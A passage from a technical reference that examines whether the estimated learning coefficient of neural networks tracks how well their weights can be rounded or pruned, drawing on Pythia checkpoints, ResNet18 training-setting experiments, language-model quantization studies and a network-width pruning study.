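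Two quantities that both increase smoothly can have a nearly linear relationship even if neither affects the other. Suppose the critical n_q grew in proportion to the logarithm of the training step and λ̂ in proportion to the square of that logarithm, for unrelated reasons. A straight line would then fit the two with an R² of 0.997 across checkpoints spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale between steps 2,000 and 90,000 (calculated for this reference).

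The linear relationship between λ̂ and the critical n_q is a useful check on λ̂, because it wouldn't appear if λ̂ were mostly sampling noise. But any sampled quantity that increased steadily with training would pass the same check, including one that only tracked the growing steepness of the loss.

Comparing different models at the same step would remove the effect of training time, and Pythia seems well suited to this because every model saw the same data in the same order. However, the sampler's settings varied with model size, so the estimates may not be comparable between models. The remaining evidence comes from cases where λ̂ and the step diverge. In the 6.9-billion-weight model, λ̂ kept rising late in training while the critical compression fraction for factorization stayed flat, so λ̂ did not predict this kind of compressibility there. The last checkpoint of the 14-million-weight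 model could have shown whether fragility jumps when λ̂ does, but Urdshals and colleagues excluded it.

### The size of the predicted effect

At ε = 0.5, the bits-per-weight formula b ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) predicts λ/d bits, because log₂(1/ε) is 1. For λ = 300 and d = 6.9 billion weights, this is about 4 × 10⁻⁸ bits per weight. The coarsest grid in the experiment uses 2 bits per weight, so the measured value is at least 46 million times the predicted one (calculated for this reference).

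Underestimates of λ alone can't explain the gap. Even with the largest possible λ for a model with d weights, d/2, the formula gives only half a bit at this tolerance, not 2 bits. The volume law holds in the limit of small ε, and 0.5 nats is far from that limit, so the constant that the formula omits can matter more than the term it keeps.

Multiplying the formula by a constant doesn't fix it either. If the number of bits per weight were proportional to λ/d, a model with 14 million weights would need almost 500 times as many bits per weight as one with 6.9 billion weights and the same λ. The larger model needs at least 2, so the smaller one would need almost 1,000. For a single model, d is fixed, so the number of bits per weight could still be linear in λ̂, but the slope would have to be fitted to data.

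The formula also predicts far too small a change during training. For the critical n_q to increase from 4 to 6 in the largest model, λ would have to grow by about 4 billion, but the estimates of λ for these models are in the hundreds (calculated for this reference).

### The shape of the relationship

According to the formula, log n_q should be linear in λ. A quadratic loss instead suggests that n_q should grow like the square root of λ̂, at least when λ̂ increases because more directions become equally steep. Urdshals and colleagues describe n_q itself as linear in λ̂ in their results, but in their introduction they say the linear relationship is with compressibility in bits, which would be log₂ n_q.

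An R² of 0.98 isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities. The table, calculated for this reference, shows how well a straight line fits n_q against λ̂ if the true relationship is a noise-free curve and the values of λ̂ are evenly spaced.

| True relationship | Range covered | R² of a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| n_q proportional to √λ̂ | λ̂ triples | 0.995 |
| n_q proportional to √λ̂ | λ̂ grows tenfold | 0.983 |
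| log n_q linear in λ̂ | n_q doubles | 0.992 |
| log n_q linear in λ̂ | n_q quadruples | 0.969 |

Varying the tolerance would be a sharper test. For example, a checkpoint might need n_q = 16, or 4 bits, at a tolerance of 0.5 nats. If the number of bits is proportional to log₂(1/ε), as in the formula with a fitted constant, tightening the tolerance to 0.125 nats raises the requirement to 12 bits, or n_q = 4,096. If the loss is quadratic and m stays the same, the step Δ only has to halve, which takes n_q = 30 (calculated for this reference). Urdshals and colleagues already collected the data for this comparison by measuring the loss over a range of n_q, but they didn't fit an exponent to those curves.

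### The size of the weights

The growth of the weights could also explain part of the trend, because the critical n_q depends on the ratio of m to the largest tolerable step Δ. Suppose a single weight has loss (w − w*)² and w* moves from 1 to 2. The curvature and the tolerable absolute error stay the same, and λ is still ½. But the grid has to cover twice the range, so a model that needed n_q = 16 would need n_q = 30 (calculated for this reference).

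Relative noise depends on weight size in a similar way, because larger weights receive more noise. In the Pythia experiments, the two measures that scale with the weights followed λ̂ fairly well, but absolute noise, which doesn't scale with them, did not. Urdshals and colleagues mention the changing size of the weights as a complication for absolute noise only, but it could equally have helped produce the cleaner trends in the other two.

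Under very strong localization, λ̂ is approximately a rescaled Hessian trace. If that held for the Pythia estimates and the loss were quadratic up to the tolerance, the critical σ for absolute noise would be proportional to 1/√λ̂, so it would fall by more than half as λ̂ grew from 100 to 500 (calculated for this reference). The mixed result for absolute noise means that at least one of these assumptions fails. A loss increase of 0.5 nats may be too large for the quadratic approximation. The sampler also adjusts its step size for each weight, so in short chains its noise differs from noise of equal size on every weight.

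### Learning rate, batch size and momentum in an image classifier

Experiments that change something other than training time avoid part of this problem. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 data set, changing one training setting at a time. They varied the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step) from 0.005 to 0.2, the batch size (the number of images used for each step) from 16 to 1,024, and momentum (how much of each step carries over into the next) from 0 to 0.9. They repeated every run with five random seeds and kept the sampler's settings the same within each set of runs.

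Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave a lower λ̂ and higher test accuracy. Training loss reached zero in most runs, so it couldn't have distinguished them. Adding a penalty on large weights also lowered λ̂, even though the sampler used the loss without the penalty. Lau and colleagues reached very similar conclusions when they repeated the learning-rate and batch-size experiments with a momentum of 0.9.

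λ̂ differs between networks trained for the same number of steps, so it doesn't depend only on the step count. But the comparisons mix several effects. Every network in the batch-size experiment trained for 100,000 steps, so networks with smaller batches made far fewer passes through the 50,000 training images. A batch size of 16 gives 32 passes, and a batch size of 1,024 gives 2,048 (calculated for this reference). Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all make training noisier, so the three results may share a cause.

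Lau and colleagues note that the true λ for ResNet18 is unknown, so only the relative values are informative. Steepness may explain much of the difference between the estimates. If nβ followed Watanabe's rule for 50,000 images, it was about 4,600. The learning-rate runs used a step size of 0.0000002 and chains of 3,000 steps. At that value of nβ, the variance along a direction of curvature 0.04 would have reached only about a tenth of its long-run value by the end of the chain (calculated for this reference). The estimates therefore mostly reflect steeper directions, and a training setting that flattens those directions would lower λ̂ without necessarily changing λ.

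Lau and colleagues did not report rounding or pruning these networks, so the results show how training settings affect λ̂ but not whether networks with lower λ̂ compress better.

### Learning rate and rounding in language models

In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) studied how training settings affect the loss increase from rounding a network's weights. They measured this increase as a fraction of the original loss, using checkpoints from six families of open language models with up to 32 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. They rounded weights to 3 or 4 bits with GPTQ, a widely used method that chooses the rounded weights so that each layer's outputs change as little as possible on sample data.

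In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, the learning rate stayed constant for about 10 trillion tokens and then fell towards zero. The rounding error increased early in training, stayed fairly level for trillions of tokens, and rose sharply only when the learning rate began to fall.

To separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the amount of data, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a model with 160 million weights to Pythia's specifications for up to 100 billion tokens. They lowered the learning rate at several points, the earliest after 12 billion tokens. The resulting models had seen very different amounts of data, but their rounding errors were comparable. While the learning rate was constant, the error rose only slightly.

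Two 2024 studies, one led by Tanishq Kumar and the other by Xu Ouyang, concluded that rounding a model's weights does more harm as the model trains on more data. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues reproduced this trend with a learning rate that falls along a cosine curve. When the learning rate instead stayed constant and then fell, the error from rounding grew more slowly with the amount of data in a 70-million-weight model and did not grow at all in a 160-million-weight model. They conclude that the learning-rate schedule accounts for most of the earlier trend.

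This matters for the Pythia results because they come from checkpoints along single training runs. Language models of that period mostly used cosine schedules. If Pythia's learning rate was falling between steps 2,000 and 90,000, part of the rise in the critical n_q may be due to the lower learning rate rather than the additional data. λ̂ could rise for the same reason, since it was higher at lower learning rates in the ResNet18 experiments.

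Higher peak learning rates also consistently gave smaller rounding errors. Models trained at 0.001 and 0.003 had similar loss before rounding, but the one trained at 0.003 had lower loss at low precision. Stronger weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, had the same effect to a lesser degree.

Averaging the weights from several recent checkpoints also helped. Compared with models trained with a falling learning rate, the averaged model had a higher loss at full precision but a lower loss at 3 bits. This resembles the trade-off in the two-part code, where a solution with a slightly higher loss can be better if its weights need less precision.

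Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues measured the shape of the basins with the Hessian trace and the largest curvature rather than the LLC. In the 160-million-weight model, the trace stayed stable while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when the learning rate fell, closely following the rounding error. Models trained with higher learning rates had a smaller trace. Rounding moved their weights further from the original values but raised the loss less, so their basins must have been flatter in the directions in which rounding moved the weights.

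These results fit the quadratic account of rounding, in which the increase in loss depends on the trace of the Hessian. They don't establish that curvature is the cause, because changing the learning rate affects both curvature and the increase in loss. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues offer that explanation only as a hypothesis.

Higher learning rates lowered λ̂ in ResNet18 and made language models easier to round. We would expect this if λ̂ tracks compressibility, but neither study measured both λ̂ and ease of rounding on the same network. The 160-million-weight models would make a good test. Those trained for different amounts of time had similar rounding errors, so they should have about the same λ̂ if it tracks compressibility and not training time.

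### Network width and pruning

In an August 2026 study, Matveev and colleagues varied the network's width instead of its training time. Their results support the idea that simple pruning misses some of a network's redundancy, but they did not use the LLC to measure it.

Their measure, the behavioural recovery rank, starts from the difference between the trained weights and a reference point, which is zero in the teacher–student experiments and the initial weights in the handwritten-digit experiments. They keep only the part of this difference that lies along the k steepest directions of the behavioural loss and test the resulting network. The recovery rank is the smallest k that restores a chosen level of performance.

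This rank, unlike λ, depends on how far the trained weights are from the reference point. Suppose the loss is 100(w1 − 1)² + (w2 − a)² and the reference point is zero. If a = 0, keeping only the steepest direction restores the solution exactly, so the rank is 1. If a = 1, keeping only that direction leaves a loss of 1, so the rank is 2 at any loss tolerance below 1. λ is 1 in both cases (calculated for this report).

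The number of directions needed also depends on the order in which they are added. Matveev and colleagues needed roughly half as many when they ranked the directions by curvature times the square of the distance the weights had moved along each one. Under the quadratic approximation, this is the best order for reducing the behavioural loss. At every width, all three pruning methods kept more weights than the number of directions needed with this ranking.

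Matveev and colleagues caution that retraining or quantization might compress the networks further than their one-shot pruning did, which could narrow the gap between the recovery rank and the number of weights kept. They also note that, for small k, the reconstructed weights can be so far from the trained ones that the Hessian no longer describes the loss. Estimating λ̂ for the same networks would show whether it levels off once the network is wide enough, as the recovery rank does at moderate tolerances, or keeps growing, as the number of weights that pruning retains does.
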